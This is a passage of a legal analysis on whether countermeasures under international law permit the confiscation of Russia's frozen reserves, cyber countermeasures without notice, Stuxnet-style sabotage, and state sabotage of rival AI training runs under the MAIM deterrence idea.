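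This objection also affects the purpose of the measure. In Paddeu's account, a countermeasure imposes a burden and offers the prospect of relief. Money that Russia has lost for good gives it no reason to comply. Chatham House would allow a countermeasure to secure reparation directly, but Paddeu points out that Article 49 refers to inducing a state, not inducing reparation. The French version of the ICJ's Danube judgment uses *inciter*, to encourage. Moiseienko replies that this treats one word in a statement of customary law as if it came from a domestic statute. He is right that customary law does not depend on exact wording, but the requirement that countermeasures be temporary does not rest on that word alone.

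Specialists are divided. Moiseienko, who defends confiscation, thinks the weight of authority supports him and cites a memorandum whose signatories include Harold Koh and Philippe Sands. The Dutch government's advisory committee on international law disagrees. Voetelink concedes that using the reserves may not meet the criteria for a countermeasure. He would instead justify it as an exceptional measure *in extremis*, though he concedes that customary law does not yet recognise such a category.

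### Temporary and reversible

A measure is temporary if the state imposing it will end it when the other state complies. It is reversible if ending it would undo most of its effects. A flight ban that drives an airline out of business can be temporary even though some of its effects are permanent. A confiscation might be reversible in theory, because the money still exists, but it is not temporary, because nobody intends to return the money.

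The difference matters because only Article 49(3) contains the words "as far as possible". Article 49(2) limits countermeasures to non-performance "for the time being" without that qualification, and Article 53 places no such qualification on the duty to end a countermeasure once the other state has complied. Even if a government showed that no reversible measure was available, it would still have to show that its measure was temporary.

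A countermeasure can be temporary without having an end date. In the December 2025 regulation, the Council of the European Union prohibited transfers "on a temporary basis", although the ban may last for many years. To count as temporary, it must end if Russia complies. According to Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* (2026), a Commission official told the European Parliament that the funds would stay frozen until Russia ended the war, paid compensation and no longer posed such threats. The last condition goes beyond stopping the breach and repairing the damage, though it resembles the guarantees of non-repetition that a state in breach sometimes owes.

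The loans could give governments a stronger reason to prolong the freeze. Report's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026) attributes to a Commission spokesman a plan to keep the assets frozen for at least 35 years. This news item relies on Russian media, so it needs some caution. Repaying about €140 billion from income of €3 billion to €4 billion a year would take roughly that long. If Russia complied after ten years, Article 53 would require the governments to release the reserves, whether or not their creditors had been repaid. Continuing the freeze to repay the creditors would no longer be lawful as a countermeasure, even if the freeze remained reversible.

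### "As far as possible"

States must prefer a reversible countermeasure only where it is lawful and effective. Freezing Russia's reserves is reversible, so governments must keep to the freeze if it is effective. A supporter of confiscation can argue that it is not, because more than four years of freezing have not ended the war.

Chatham House gives this answer some support, saying that measures that are difficult to reverse can be more coercive and therefore more effective. It also says many people think confiscation would let governments use the money immediately to repair the harm. But repairing harm in Ukraine is a different aim from persuading Russia to comply. That the freeze hasn't changed Russia's conduct also doesn't show that confiscation would do better, since Russia would then have less to recover by complying.

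It is unclear whether a state with no effective reversible option may take an irreversible measure. Chatham House reads the qualification generously, as requiring a reversible measure only if one is available. Paddeu is more doubtful. She notes that the ILC's discussions of the phrase focused on effects, which suggests that members wanted to tolerate irreversible consequences of reversible measures, such as the airline's losses, but not irreversible measures themselves. Her account fits the examples, although the commentary does not expressly limit the phrase in this way.

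Even on the generous view, the ILC's warning that irreparable damage "could amount to punishment" still applies. Paddeu treats reversibility and punishment as separate questions, because a reversible measure can be punitive if it is excessive, and a state may do irreversible damage without wanting to punish anyone. Irreparable damage is better understood as evidence of a punitive purpose, and the state would have to answer that evidence.

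### What money can replace

The best argument for confiscation depends on money being interchangeable, as few other things are. One euro is as good as another, and interest can make up for much of the delay in returning it. Computer equipment is different, even though a state could buy its rival new machines of the same model. A state could also rebuild an embassy to the original plans, but ILC members still considered the destruction of an embassy irreversible. Paying for a replacement looks more like compensating for damage than ending a countermeasure.

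A state can restore a rival's data only if a copy still exists. If it encrypts the files and keeps the key, it can hand over the key later. If it destroys the only copy, for example by deleting the weights of an unfinished model, paying the rival won't bring the data back, though the rival may be able to produce something similar by repeating the work.

Nobody can return lost time, but the law tolerates some loss of time as a side effect, since every freeze and flight ban causes some. For an airline, a lost month mostly means lost revenue, which money can compensate. A company or country racing a competitor may lose its lead in a month, and money may not restore it. A saboteur that meant to take away its rival's lead will also find it hard to describe the delay as a side effect.

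## States that reject advance notice for cyber countermeasures

Several governments say they need not always warn a state before taking cyber countermeasures against it, because malware may have to stay hidden for longer than an asset freeze. A government can freeze bank deposits without warning and then announce it, as Western governments did with Russia's reserves.

Article 52(2) lets a state take an urgent countermeasure without notice, but the state must still demand compliance first. Most governments that want flexibility in cyberspace also rely on urgency. The United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and Costa Rica would also excuse a state from giving notice when its countermeasure depends on surprise or secret methods. None of the four has expressly claimed that a state may permanently conceal that it took the countermeasure.

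### The national positions

*Countermeasures* reproduces statements that 26 states made between 2016 and April 2024. Fifteen of these states accept or suggest some exception to the duties to make a demand or give notice. The table covers those fifteen, along with Germany, Ireland and Brazil.

| State | Demand first? | Notification first? | Reason given for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Must invoke the other state's responsibility | Yes, unless urgent | Enforcing rights and preventing further damage |
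| France (2019) | Unclear | Yes, with exceptions | Protecting its rights when attackers are hard to trace |
| Italy (2021) | Generally yes, unless urgent | Generally yes, unless urgent | Enforcing rights and preventing further damage |
| Switzerland (2021) | Yes, unless urgent | Yes, including the planned measures, unless urgent | Enforcing rights and preventing further damage |
| United States (2016, 2021) | Generally yes, unless urgent | No clear position | Preserving the injured state's rights |
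| Sweden (2022) | Silent | Yes, unless urgent | Preserving the injured state's rights |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes | Yes, unless urgent | Preserving the injured state's rights |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | Yes, unless urgent | Urgency, which may arise especially in cyberspace |
| United Kingdom (2018, 2021) | Not always | Not always | Protecting secret capabilities and keeping the measure effective |
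| Israel (2020) | Silent | No absolute duty | Fast events, and a target that could thwart the measure |
| Norway (2021) | Unclear | Yes, with exceptions | Protecting secret methods and keeping the measure effective |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Avoiding steps that would defeat the measure |
| Finland (2020) | Implied | May need adjusting | Slow attribution of cyber operations |
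| Canada (2022) | Silent | Undecided | The unique nature of cyberspace |
| Denmark (2023) | Silent | Yes, where feasible | Practical difficulty in cyberspace |
| Germany (2021) | Silent | Silent | None |
| Ireland (2023) | Silent | Silent | None |
| Brazil (2021) | Silent | Silent | None, but doubts that the rules on countermeasures are custom |

The other eight states, including Australia, Japan and Russia, discussed countermeasures without addressing either duty. The collection contains no statement by the African Union, although HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States* lists it and the European Union as the two regional organisations with published positions on international law in cyberspace.

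Governments have continued to publish positions since April 2024. Colombia issued a paper in February 2025, and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports new statements from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea later that year. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The article's list of points of agreement includes the purpose of countermeasures and a state's freedom to answer a cyber operation by other means, but not a rule on advance notice.

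### Urgency

The Dutch government would not require notice when a state must act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. Its example of a countermeasure is shutting down a network that another state is using for an attack. If the victim had to give notice and wait, the attack would continue. Italy and Switzerland give almost the same reason, while Austria and Sweden rely on the exception in Article 52. These governments are mostly applying the existing notice rule to a new technology.

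France argues, less convincingly, that urgent countermeasures are especially relevant in cyberspace because attackers conceal themselves and are hard to trace. But a state must trace an attack before it can lawfully take countermeasures, so when tracing is hard, a state usually needs more time. The difficulty justifies haste only if the attacker, once found, is likely to disappear again.

Some governments also let urgency excuse the demand. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said an injured state generally had to make a demand, so that the other state would know about the claim and could respond. In 2021 the United States repeated this but added an exception for urgent countermeasures. In her Chatham House paper *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, Dias (2024) counts at least five states that would sometimes drop the demand: the United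 States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. The Czech Republic and Austria mention an exception only for notification.

Canada, Denmark and Finland have not settled on a test. Canada wants state practice to define the duty to notify more precisely. Denmark accepts the duty but doubts that states can always observe it in cyberspace. It also finds the meaning of reversibility unclear there. Finland says only that some procedural requirements may need adjusting.

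### The British argument

Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, set out the United Kingdom's position in a 2018 speech. He accepted the usual limits on countermeasures and disagreed with the ILC only on prior notice. He said the United Kingdom was not always obliged to notify the hostile state before responding to "covert cyber intrusion". He argued that it "could not be right" for international law to make a country expose "highly sensitive capabilities" when defending itself.

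Wright added the condition that the "covertness and secrecy" of the countermeasure must themselves be necessary and proportionate to the original breach. A state must therefore justify the secrecy as well as the harm. If it could end an intrusion just as well by openly withholding a payment as by secretly disabling a server, the secrecy would be unnecessary, though disabling the server might be proportionate in its effects. A minor intrusion might also be too slight to justify a secret response, even if an open response of the same severity would be lawful.

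In 2021 the UK government widened its claim in two ways. It said that "prior notice" included the demand for compliance, so a state might sometimes skip the demand as well as the notice. It also extended the exception to any countermeasure that depends on covert cyber capabilities, even if the original breach did not involve computers. The government argued that notice could expose those capabilities and "prejudice the very effectiveness" of the countermeasure.

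The condition also changed. Wright had compared the secrecy with the seriousness of the breach, but the decision to act without notice must now be necessary and proportionate to the purpose of inducing compliance. That could favour secrecy if the breach is small but the other state is stubborn.

Wright's exception would not cover sabotage of an AI training run on a state's own computers, because that state is not intruding on anyone else's. The 2021 version, which extends the exception to all covert cyber countermeasures, could cover it if the saboteur showed that it needed to act without notice. That would be difficult for a state that could put pressure on its rival openly, for example by suspending chip deliveries.

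Concern about exposing capabilities is a weak reason to skip notification, because Article 52, read literally, does not require the notice to describe the countermeasure. The United Kingdom also insists that a state may respond to a cyber operation by non-cyber means, so a state can often choose a countermeasure that would not reveal a secret capability.

Some demands reveal more than others. If Britain tells an intruder to leave its networks, the intruder learns that Britain has found it and may work out how. A demand to stop a secret training run could expose a spy. The injured state can reduce this risk by wording its demand generally, but may not be able to remove it. If the rival has announced the run publicly, a demand to stop it reveals no secrets.

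### The Israeli argument

Roy Schöndorf, Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, said in 2020 that there was "no absolute duty" to notify the other state before a cyber countermeasure. He contrasted cyber operations with trade, where a state can announce a measure, give the other side a chance to reconsider, and still impose the measure later. In cyberspace, events can move extremely fast and a target that expects an operation may be able to block it, so he argued that announcing a countermeasure would often make it useless and in some cases would also harm the injured state's interests.

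The Air Services dispute supports the comparison, because advance notice did not help France block the American flight ban. Schöndorf's argument is stronger than the British worry about exposure, because even a notice that reveals nothing about the method puts the target on guard.

But the injured state may be able to respond without malware, even if malware depends on surprise. Schöndorf also said "often", which allows for cases where notice would do no harm, such as when the target cannot repair a known weakness in time.

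He presented Israel as following the United Kingdom, the United States and others. The United States had rejected a duty to notify while the ILC was drafting its articles, but it has not claimed an exception for secrecy in its statements on cyberspace. In March 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said only that states disagreed about whether secrecy or urgency could excuse a lack of notice. He thought countermeasures would commonly be unavailable because a government often cannot establish in time that an operation was unlawful and that a particular state was behind it.

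### Norway and Costa Rica

Norway says an injured state should tell the other state what the breach was, why it blames that state, and that it plans to take countermeasures. The injured state may skip this if giving notice "might reveal sensitive methods or capabilities" or prevent the countermeasure from having the necessary effect. The word "might" makes this exception easy to meet. Norway's example is a cyber operation to disrupt another state's ability to interfere in an election. Norway requires the countermeasure to be necessary and proportionate but, unlike the United Kingdom, does not say that the decision to act without notice must be too.

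Costa Rica's exception is the broadest. In 2022, criminals based in Russia attacked the country's government computers with ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays. According to Dias, the attacks paralysed the tax and customs systems, and Costa Rica refused to pay the $25 million ransom. In its position paper, published the following year, Costa Rica acknowledges that the procedural conditions exist to prevent disputes from escalating into conflict. But it excuses a state from the demand, the notification and the offer to negotiate whenever complying with them would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. The exception does not depend on urgency or covert capabilities.

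### Timing, method and authorship

A state may want to hide when it will take a countermeasure, hide the method so that it can use the same tool again, or keep the target from ever learning who was responsible. An argument for one kind of secrecy does not automatically support the others.

All the exceptions to notification allow some secrecy about timing. The Dutch, Italian, Swiss, Swedish, Czech and Austrian exceptions allow it only in urgent cases, and France also describes its exception as one for urgent countermeasures. The American exception concerns the demand, but it can also help a state that needs to act at once. Israel and Costa Rica would let a state keep the timing secret whenever a warning would enable the target to defeat the countermeasure.

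The United Kingdom and Norway also let a state keep its method secret. Their reason still applies after the countermeasure has worked, because the state may want to use the same tool again years later. Israel and Costa Rica would allow this secrecy where knowing the method would help the target defend itself. Switzerland is stricter and in principle expects a state to announce "what measures it is planning to take", unless the state has to respond immediately.

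No government in the table expressly supports lasting secrecy about authorship. Norway would allow a state to act without "prior notification", the United Kingdom without "prior notice", and Israel without notifying the other state "in advance". These phrases don't settle what the state must say afterwards. Wright's phrase "covertness and secrecy" could include authorship, but he justified secrecy as a way to protect capabilities, and a government can admit that it disabled a server without explaining how it got in.

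Israel comes closest to defending secrecy about who carried out a countermeasure. In the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, Schöndorf cites national security and foreign relations as considerations in whether a state discloses an attack, who carried it out or the actions that followed. But he claims "exclusive discretion" only over information about who carried out the original attack. That discretion lets a state withhold its evidence against another state, which is different from a right to hide its own countermeasure from that state.

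If a state admitted sabotaging a training run, engineers who had blamed faulty equipment would start looking for malware and might find the tool the state wanted to reuse. But if the state says nothing, the engineers' government may not connect the failure with its own breach of international law. The same problem arises with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

### Giving notice afterwards

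Dias would let an injured state keep the timing and method of its countermeasures secret but would still require it to make a demand first, even if only in general terms. In an urgent case, the state could act immediately after making the demand. For example, Costa Rica could have called publicly for an end to the ransomware attacks without revealing any plan to disable the attackers' servers.

She would excuse the state from giving notice and offering talks in advance, even without urgency, but only if those steps would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure and if the opportunity to settle the dispute peacefully is not lost.

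Dias argues that the two states can still settle their dispute if the injured state gives notice and offers talks after taking the countermeasure. By then the other state will have ignored a demand, which may show that it was not ready to negotiate. The countermeasure might even persuade it to negotiate.

She also gives examples in which urgency would be the wrong test. After a genocide or serious environmental harm, the damage may already be done and action no longer urgent, but the responsible state may still refuse to discuss reparation. The injured state could then have good reason to act without warning, although Article 52(2) would not clearly allow it to.

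The first part of Dias's test resembles Costa Rica's exception, and the second part adds a limit that Costa Rica leaves out. Permanent secrecy about authorship would probably fail the second part. Even if the two states kept negotiating about the original breach, the target could not challenge the legality of sabotage it did not know about, or offer to comply in return for an end to it.

Dias does not say how soon the notice must follow. Her reasoning suggests that a state should give notice as soon as doing so would no longer defeat the countermeasure. A state that used malware to pause a rival's training run could announce this once the machines had stopped, and offer to let them restart if the rival complied. But if the malware has to corrupt the model unnoticed for six months, notice at the end comes too late for the rival to avoid the damage by complying.

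Dias presents the test as her own reading of the law. No government has adopted both parts of it, so a state that followed it could not be sure a tribunal would agree.

### The strict view and the risk of escalation

The Czech Republic takes the strict view that Article 52 applies to cyber operations as it does to everything else, and that only the existing exception for urgency can excuse a lack of notice. China and Brazil have wider concerns about countermeasures. In 2017 China urged states not to introduce countermeasures into cyberspace at all, because it feared an arms race and confrontation. In 2021 Brazil said that states should first discuss whether countermeasures are a lawful response to cyber operations, and should give priority to peaceful settlement.

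Brazil explained how a cyber countermeasure could make a conflict worse. Attackers can pose as somebody else, and some states lack the technical means to check who was responsible, so a victim may retaliate against an innocent state. Cyber operations also unfold quickly, which leaves little time to correct a mistake before the conflict spreads beyond computers.

Advance notice reduces some of these risks. It lets an innocent state object before it is harmed and a guilty one learn what it must do to avoid the countermeasure. Without notice, a government that finds malware in one of its data centres cannot tell whether the code is meant to stop a single training run or prepare an attack on the power grid. It may assume the worst or blame the wrong country. Announcing the countermeasure later helps only if that government has not already retaliated.

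Notice can also speed up the disputed run, because a government that expects sabotage may rush to finish it. Dias also cites writers who think countermeasures in cyberspace can reduce the risk of an arms race. But the strict view's argument about mistakes is persuasive. A state acting in secret must decide alone whether there was a breach, who committed it and whether secrecy is necessary, and nobody outside its government can check those decisions in time.

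Some governments also limit what a state may do to prepare. Austria says the law of state responsibility cannot justify exploiting weaknesses in another state's networks, or planting "logic bombs" (code that waits for a trigger), before that state has committed a wrongful act. Germany allows a state planning a countermeasure to explore foreign networks to assess possible side effects, but only if the exploration itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. Germany does not say whether those conditions include notice, which would defeat most such exploration.

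### Whether the law has changed

Official statements can count as state practice and show what states believe the law to be, so the published positions could help change customary law. They matter even more in cyberspace because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, operations are often secret and written positions may be the only public evidence of how a state interprets the law.

Only four of the 26 states in *Countermeasures* clearly support an exception to the duty to give notice that goes beyond urgency, and they disagree on its terms. The United Kingdom requires the lack of notice to be necessary and proportionate. Norway considers whether notice might reveal sensitive methods, and Costa Rica considers whether the procedure would defeat the countermeasure. Israel says the duty is not absolute but does not say exactly when it applies.

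The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, estimated that about 40 of the 193 UN members had published positions on international law in cyberspace by July 2025. It noted that most of these positions covered broad topics and left specific questions open, and that states might not act in line with them. It also thought this law might develop faster than usual, because states are deliberately shaping it by publishing their views.

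Comments from many states can be mistaken for agreement among them. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* examines a related debate, over whether states that have not been injured may take countermeasures. Eleven states had commented by February 2025, but their positions varied widely, and only six clearly supported some form of such countermeasures. Some states confused helping an injured state at its request with responding to a breach that concerns all states.

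Secret operations can do little to make up for the shortage of public statements. Even if Britain or Israel has often taken countermeasures without notice, other governments cannot accept or reject a practice they do not know about. A state that wants the law to permit covert countermeasures would do more to change it by acknowledging some of them.

The duty to make a demand has therefore probably not changed, because too few states would waive it. The duty to give notice was never as well established. Germany and Ireland were among the states that objected to a strict version while the ILC was drafting its articles, so their silence in recent statements is poor evidence that they now accept one. The cyber statements continue this old disagreement more than they overturn a settled rule. A tribunal could reasonably excuse a state that made a demand, acted without warning because a warning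 would have defeated the measure, and then admitted what it had done. The statements offer very little support for excusing a state that never admitted its actions.

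## Stuxnet and whether hidden damage can induce compliance

The best-known case of secret computer sabotage is Stuxnet, malware that damaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. No government has officially claimed responsibility, so none has had to defend the operation in law. If a government did claim it as a countermeasure, it could argue that Iran had broken international law and ignored a public demand to stop. That government would find it much harder to explain how the damage could persuade Iran to comply when it had hidden the cause.

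### What happened at Natanz

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, which raises the share of the type that sustains a nuclear reaction. Power stations use lightly enriched uranium and bombs use highly enriched uranium. Iran says its programme is civilian.

Roscini's *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures* (2014) dates the main waves of Stuxnet to between June 2009 and May 2010, and an earlier version to 2007. The malware destroyed centrifuges while operators saw readings from normal operation. The press first reported it in September 2010.

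Schmitt (2014), in *"Below the Threshold" Cyber Operations*, says Stuxnet damaged more than 1,000 centrifuges. Roscini is more cautious. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported that Iran had stopped feeding uranium into a significant number of centrifuges during this period, but it is unclear how far the malware was to blame, since some of the machines may have failed because of their own defects.

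Press reports attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. According to the New York Times, the operation began in 2006 under President Bush, with Israeli cooperation, and President Obama expanded it. Roscini calls the evidence of state involvement circumstantial at best, but assumes for the sake of argument that states were responsible.

The two governments would need a legal excuse only if Stuxnet broke a rule. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen argue in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. Roscini thinks an attack like Stuxnet at least violates the target's sovereignty, and is also an unlawful intervention if the attackers meant to coerce the target. A government that says it was trying to induce Iran to comply comes close to admitting coercion, so its legal case would depend on the countermeasures defence.

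### Iran's breach and the injured state

Iran has belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970. It promised not to make nuclear weapons, and it accepted IAEA inspections under a separate safeguards agreement. Roscini, writing in late 2013, thought nobody had conclusively shown that Iran was breaking its weapons promise. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had not complied with the safeguards agreement, but Roscini considered that unproven too. He had no doubt that Iran breached the UN Security Council's 2006 order to suspend enrichment, because it continued enriching.

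But only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures, and it is hard to show that Iran had injured the United States or Israel in the legal sense. Under Article 42 of the ILC's articles, a state is injured if another state breaches an obligation owed to it individually. If the obligation is owed to a group, a member is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every member's position with regard to performing the same obligation. A disarmament treaty is the usual example of the second kind of breach, because each state disarms on the understanding that the others will too.

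The NPT looks like such a treaty, but Roscini doubts that it qualifies. It lets some members, including the United States, keep nuclear weapons. An Iranian bomb could not affect those members' performance of a duty to forgo nuclear weapons, because they have no such duty. Israel has never joined the NPT, so Iran owed it nothing under that treaty. On one reading, Iran owed its safeguards duties only to the IAEA. Iran owed all UN members a duty to obey the Security Council, but Roscini finds that its refusal specially affected none of them.

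Israel could reply that an Iranian bomb would threaten it more than anyone else. That concern is serious, but it is about what Iran might do later, and the breach that Roscini considers certain was continued enrichment. The two governments would probably have to rely on a right of uninjured states to take countermeasures, and the ILC left open whether that right exists. Roscini sees a strong argument that any such right is suspended once the Security Council has imposed mandatory sanctions, as it had on Iran.

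### A public demand but no notice

The demand is the easiest condition to meet. The Security Council had publicly told Iran what to stop, and Iran had about three years to respond before the main attacks. In Chatham House's view, an injured state can rely on a UN resolution instead of making its own demand.

Nobody is known to have notified Iran of a decision to take countermeasures. The United States and other powers negotiated with Iran over enrichment, but there is no public evidence that anyone offered to stop the sabotage if Iran complied. Iran could hardly have bargained for an end to the sabotage while it was secret.

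Some lawyers would excuse the lack of advance notice. Schmitt would let an injured state act without warning if a warning could give the other state time to fix the weakness the countermeasure exploits. According to Deeks, in *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding study by experts whom NATO's cyber defence centre convened, would waive notice that would make a countermeasure meaningless. Those behind Stuxnet could use both arguments, since a warning would have let Iran protect its centrifuges, but neither argument explains why they said nothing afterwards.

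According to Deeks, one reason for notice is that it lets the other state understand the measure as an attempt to correct its behaviour. Without that understanding, the measure may not induce compliance at all.

### Why an apparent accident cannot induce compliance

Iran could not decide to comply in order to end a countermeasure it did not know about. The centrifuges at Natanz kept failing while the engineers' instruments looked normal. The engineers had good reason to suspect bad parts or careless assembly, and no reason to connect the failures with a Security Council resolution. By contrast, when governments froze Russia's reserves, Russia knew what it had lost, who was responsible and broadly what they wanted.

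A state can hide the timing or method of a countermeasure without creating this problem, as long as the target eventually learns that someone took it.

Arguably, hidden damage still makes the breach more expensive. A government whose centrifuges keep breaking may decide that enrichment isn't worth the trouble, or accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. If Iran had suspended enrichment, the damage would also have stopped, so in a sense Iran would have benefited from complying.

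This is a fair point about how governments behave, but it does not save the defence. Iran would have been reacting to a false belief about its equipment. If it gave up for that reason, it could start again once it had better centrifuges, without having reconsidered its refusal to obey the Council. Chatham House says that a countermeasure that cannot achieve its purpose is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Damage that might lead to compliance only through a misunderstanding is unlikely to meet that test.

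The objection is weaker after September 2010, because Iran then knew about the malware and could guess who had sent it and why. Fear of further sabotage might then have influenced it. But the operation's designers had meant it to stay hidden, so its exposure is little evidence of what they intended, and they still had not told Iran how to make the sabotage stop. Iran did not suspend enrichment in response, and Roscini even reads the interim nuclear deal of November 2013 as recognising Iran's right to enrich.

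### Securing compliance by direct action

The best defence of Stuxnet is that it did not need to persuade Iran. Chatham House reads Article 49 as also allowing a state to secure compliance directly, for example by disabling the computers that are attacking it. A state that is owed compensation might likewise withhold a payment it owes the other state.

Chatham House gives several reasons for this reading. Countermeasures are coercive anyway, and Chatham House sees little difference between forcing a result directly and forcing it through pressure. The two can also be hard to separate, since a state may restrict foreign assets both to pressure their owner and to stop the owner using them in the breach. ILC reports also treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent.

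On this reading, secrecy is less of a problem. A disabled computer stops attacking whether or not its owner knows why it failed.

The wording of the ILC's articles gives some support to the opposing view. As *Countermeasures* records, a WTO panel noted in 2005 that the articles refer to inducing compliance, not enforcing it. The panel was interpreting a trade agreement, so its remark doesn't settle the question. Chatham House's reading is reasonable for a state trying to stop an attack on its own networks, because the networks could suffer serious harm while the state waited for the attacker to change its mind.

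The Security Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, so breaking a centrifuge, like disabling an attacking computer, directly stopped part of the breach. But Stuxnet did not end the breach, because Iran kept enriching with other machines. It made enrichment slower and more expensive, which is closer to ordinary pressure, and that works only if the target knows about it.

Destroying the centrifuges also went further than the Council's order. Iran could have suspended enrichment and kept every machine in working order in case the Council lifted the ban. Malware that switched the centrifuges off and let Iran restart them later would be a better parallel with the attacking computer.

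Inducement gives a state a reason to comply but leaves it the choice, whereas incapacitation takes away its ability to continue the breach, whatever it decides. Direct action to stop a breach is a limited form of incapacitation, and it is easiest to defend when it stops only the unlawful activity and lasts only as long as the breach. Breaking the equipment, by contrast, leaves the state less capable even after it has complied.

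Whoever built Stuxnet may also have wanted mainly to delay an Iranian bomb. That would be an understandable aim, but even a broad reading of "induce" does not help a state that acts to prevent a future breach.

### How a tribunal examines purpose

A government that claimed to have acted for a lawful purpose would have to prove it. Mexico failed to do so in 2007, in the case Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle brought over its tax on soft drinks. The arbitrators, working under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, examined the evidence in detail.

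From January 2002 Mexico imposed a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener other than cane sugar. This hurt the two companies, which made fructose syrup in Mexico. Mexico complained that the United States was keeping out Mexican sugar and had blocked the NAFTA procedure for resolving that dispute.

The arbitrators had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, but they could decide why Mexico had enacted the tax. They started with the text, which did not present the tax as a countermeasure. The legislative records referred briefly, once, to the sugar dispute and did not mention countermeasures. Mexico's own Supreme Court had found in 2002 that the legislature wanted to protect the sugar industry.

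The timing also counted against Mexico. It had protected its sugar producers with duties on American fructose syrup, but in 2001 it lost NAFTA and WTO rulings over those duties. Talk of a fructose tax began that year. The arbitrators concluded that protecting the sugar industry was the "true motive and intent". They accepted that a measure might have two purposes, but they expected "substantial evidence supporting inducement" from the time of its enactment. The companies won, and UNCTAD's *ADM v. Mexico* lists the award as $33.5 million.

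The arbitrators stressed that this was a finding of fact, so it does not show that every covert measure would fail. They looked for evidence from the time, which could include a secret document. A presidential order to sabotage the centrifuges only until Iran suspended enrichment would considerably strengthen the case that Stuxnet was meant to induce compliance. If planners measured success by how many months Iran lost, that would suggest the aim was incapacitation.

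No such order is public, and the press accounts describe an effort to disrupt or slow Iran's programme. The United States or Israel would therefore have to disclose internal records to support the defence. If it refused, it would be in a worse position than Mexico, which had one helpful remark in its legislative records.

### Reversibility and proportionality

Whether Stuxnet was reversible depends partly on what must be reversible. If only the suspended obligation matters, whoever deployed it could resume respecting Iran's sovereignty as soon as they removed the malware or let it stop working. If the effects matter too, the broken centrifuges count against reversibility, even though Iran could build new ones.

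Schmitt gives the example of a state flooding a website with traffic, which is easier to reverse because the service returns when the state stops. The owner cannot recover the activity lost in the meantime, but this does not make the measure unlawful. Stuxnet, by contrast, left damage that lasted after the malware had stopped running.

A state responsible for Stuxnet could argue that the duty of reversibility applies only "as far as possible" and that it had no effective reversible measure. The experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* could not agree whether a state must choose the most easily reversible option, and Deeks suggests a test of what is reasonable and feasible. A tribunal would ask why financial measures were not enough, and why malware that could reach the centrifuges had to destroy them.

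Proportionality is easier to argue if Stuxnet is judged against the seriousness of Iran's conduct. Iran was defying the Security Council over nuclear weapons, and Stuxnet damaged the equipment it was using to do so, with no known deaths. But Article 51 requires comparing a countermeasure with the injury suffered by the state taking it. If Roscini is right that Iran's breach injured no particular state, there is little injury to compare the damage with. Uncertainty about how many centrifuges the malware destroyed would make the comparison harder still.

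### Whether the damage was a use of force

All of this is irrelevant if Stuxnet was a use of force, because countermeasures may not involve force. Many lawyers think it was, mainly because it physically destroyed equipment, as a saboteur with explosives might have done. Roscini concludes that neither the use of a computer nor the aim of stopping nuclear proliferation justifies a special set of rules.

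The Arms Control Law blog post *Stuxnet an “Act of Force” Against Iran* (2013) agrees with Schmitt that the operation was unlawful force but not an armed attack. It adds that Iran would then have had a right to take its own countermeasures. On this view, two states that meant to punish or stop a breach would themselves have been responsible for a breach.

Some experts think Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack. If so, the United States and Israel would have to justify it as self-defence, and Schmitt notes that it is unclear whether they had any right to act before Iran attacked them.

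No state has publicly called Stuxnet a use of force, according to the Lieber Institute article. Deeks observes that states disagree about where the threshold for a use of force lies in cyberspace, though most set it high. Governments with their own cyber forces may prefer not to define it too precisely. The lack of public statements gives those responsible for Stuxnet some room to argue that the damage fell below the threshold, but no government has said that it did.

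## Four ways to sabotage a training run, tested against the rules

Stuxnet was built to slow a nuclear programme, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter the building of the most powerful systems. The options it describes range from quietly degrading a training run to attacking a data centre with missiles. Whether the sabotage is lawful depends heavily on which option a state picks, as an invented example with four kinds of damage shows. Of the four, a short lock-out that the saboteur admits to comes closest to meeting the rules on countermeasures.

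### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025. The three argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger other states even if its builder kept control of it, because the builder could then dominate its rivals. If the builder lost control, everyone would be at risk.

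They therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. A large data centre is easy to see from space and hard to defend. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and rivals could sabotage the construction too.

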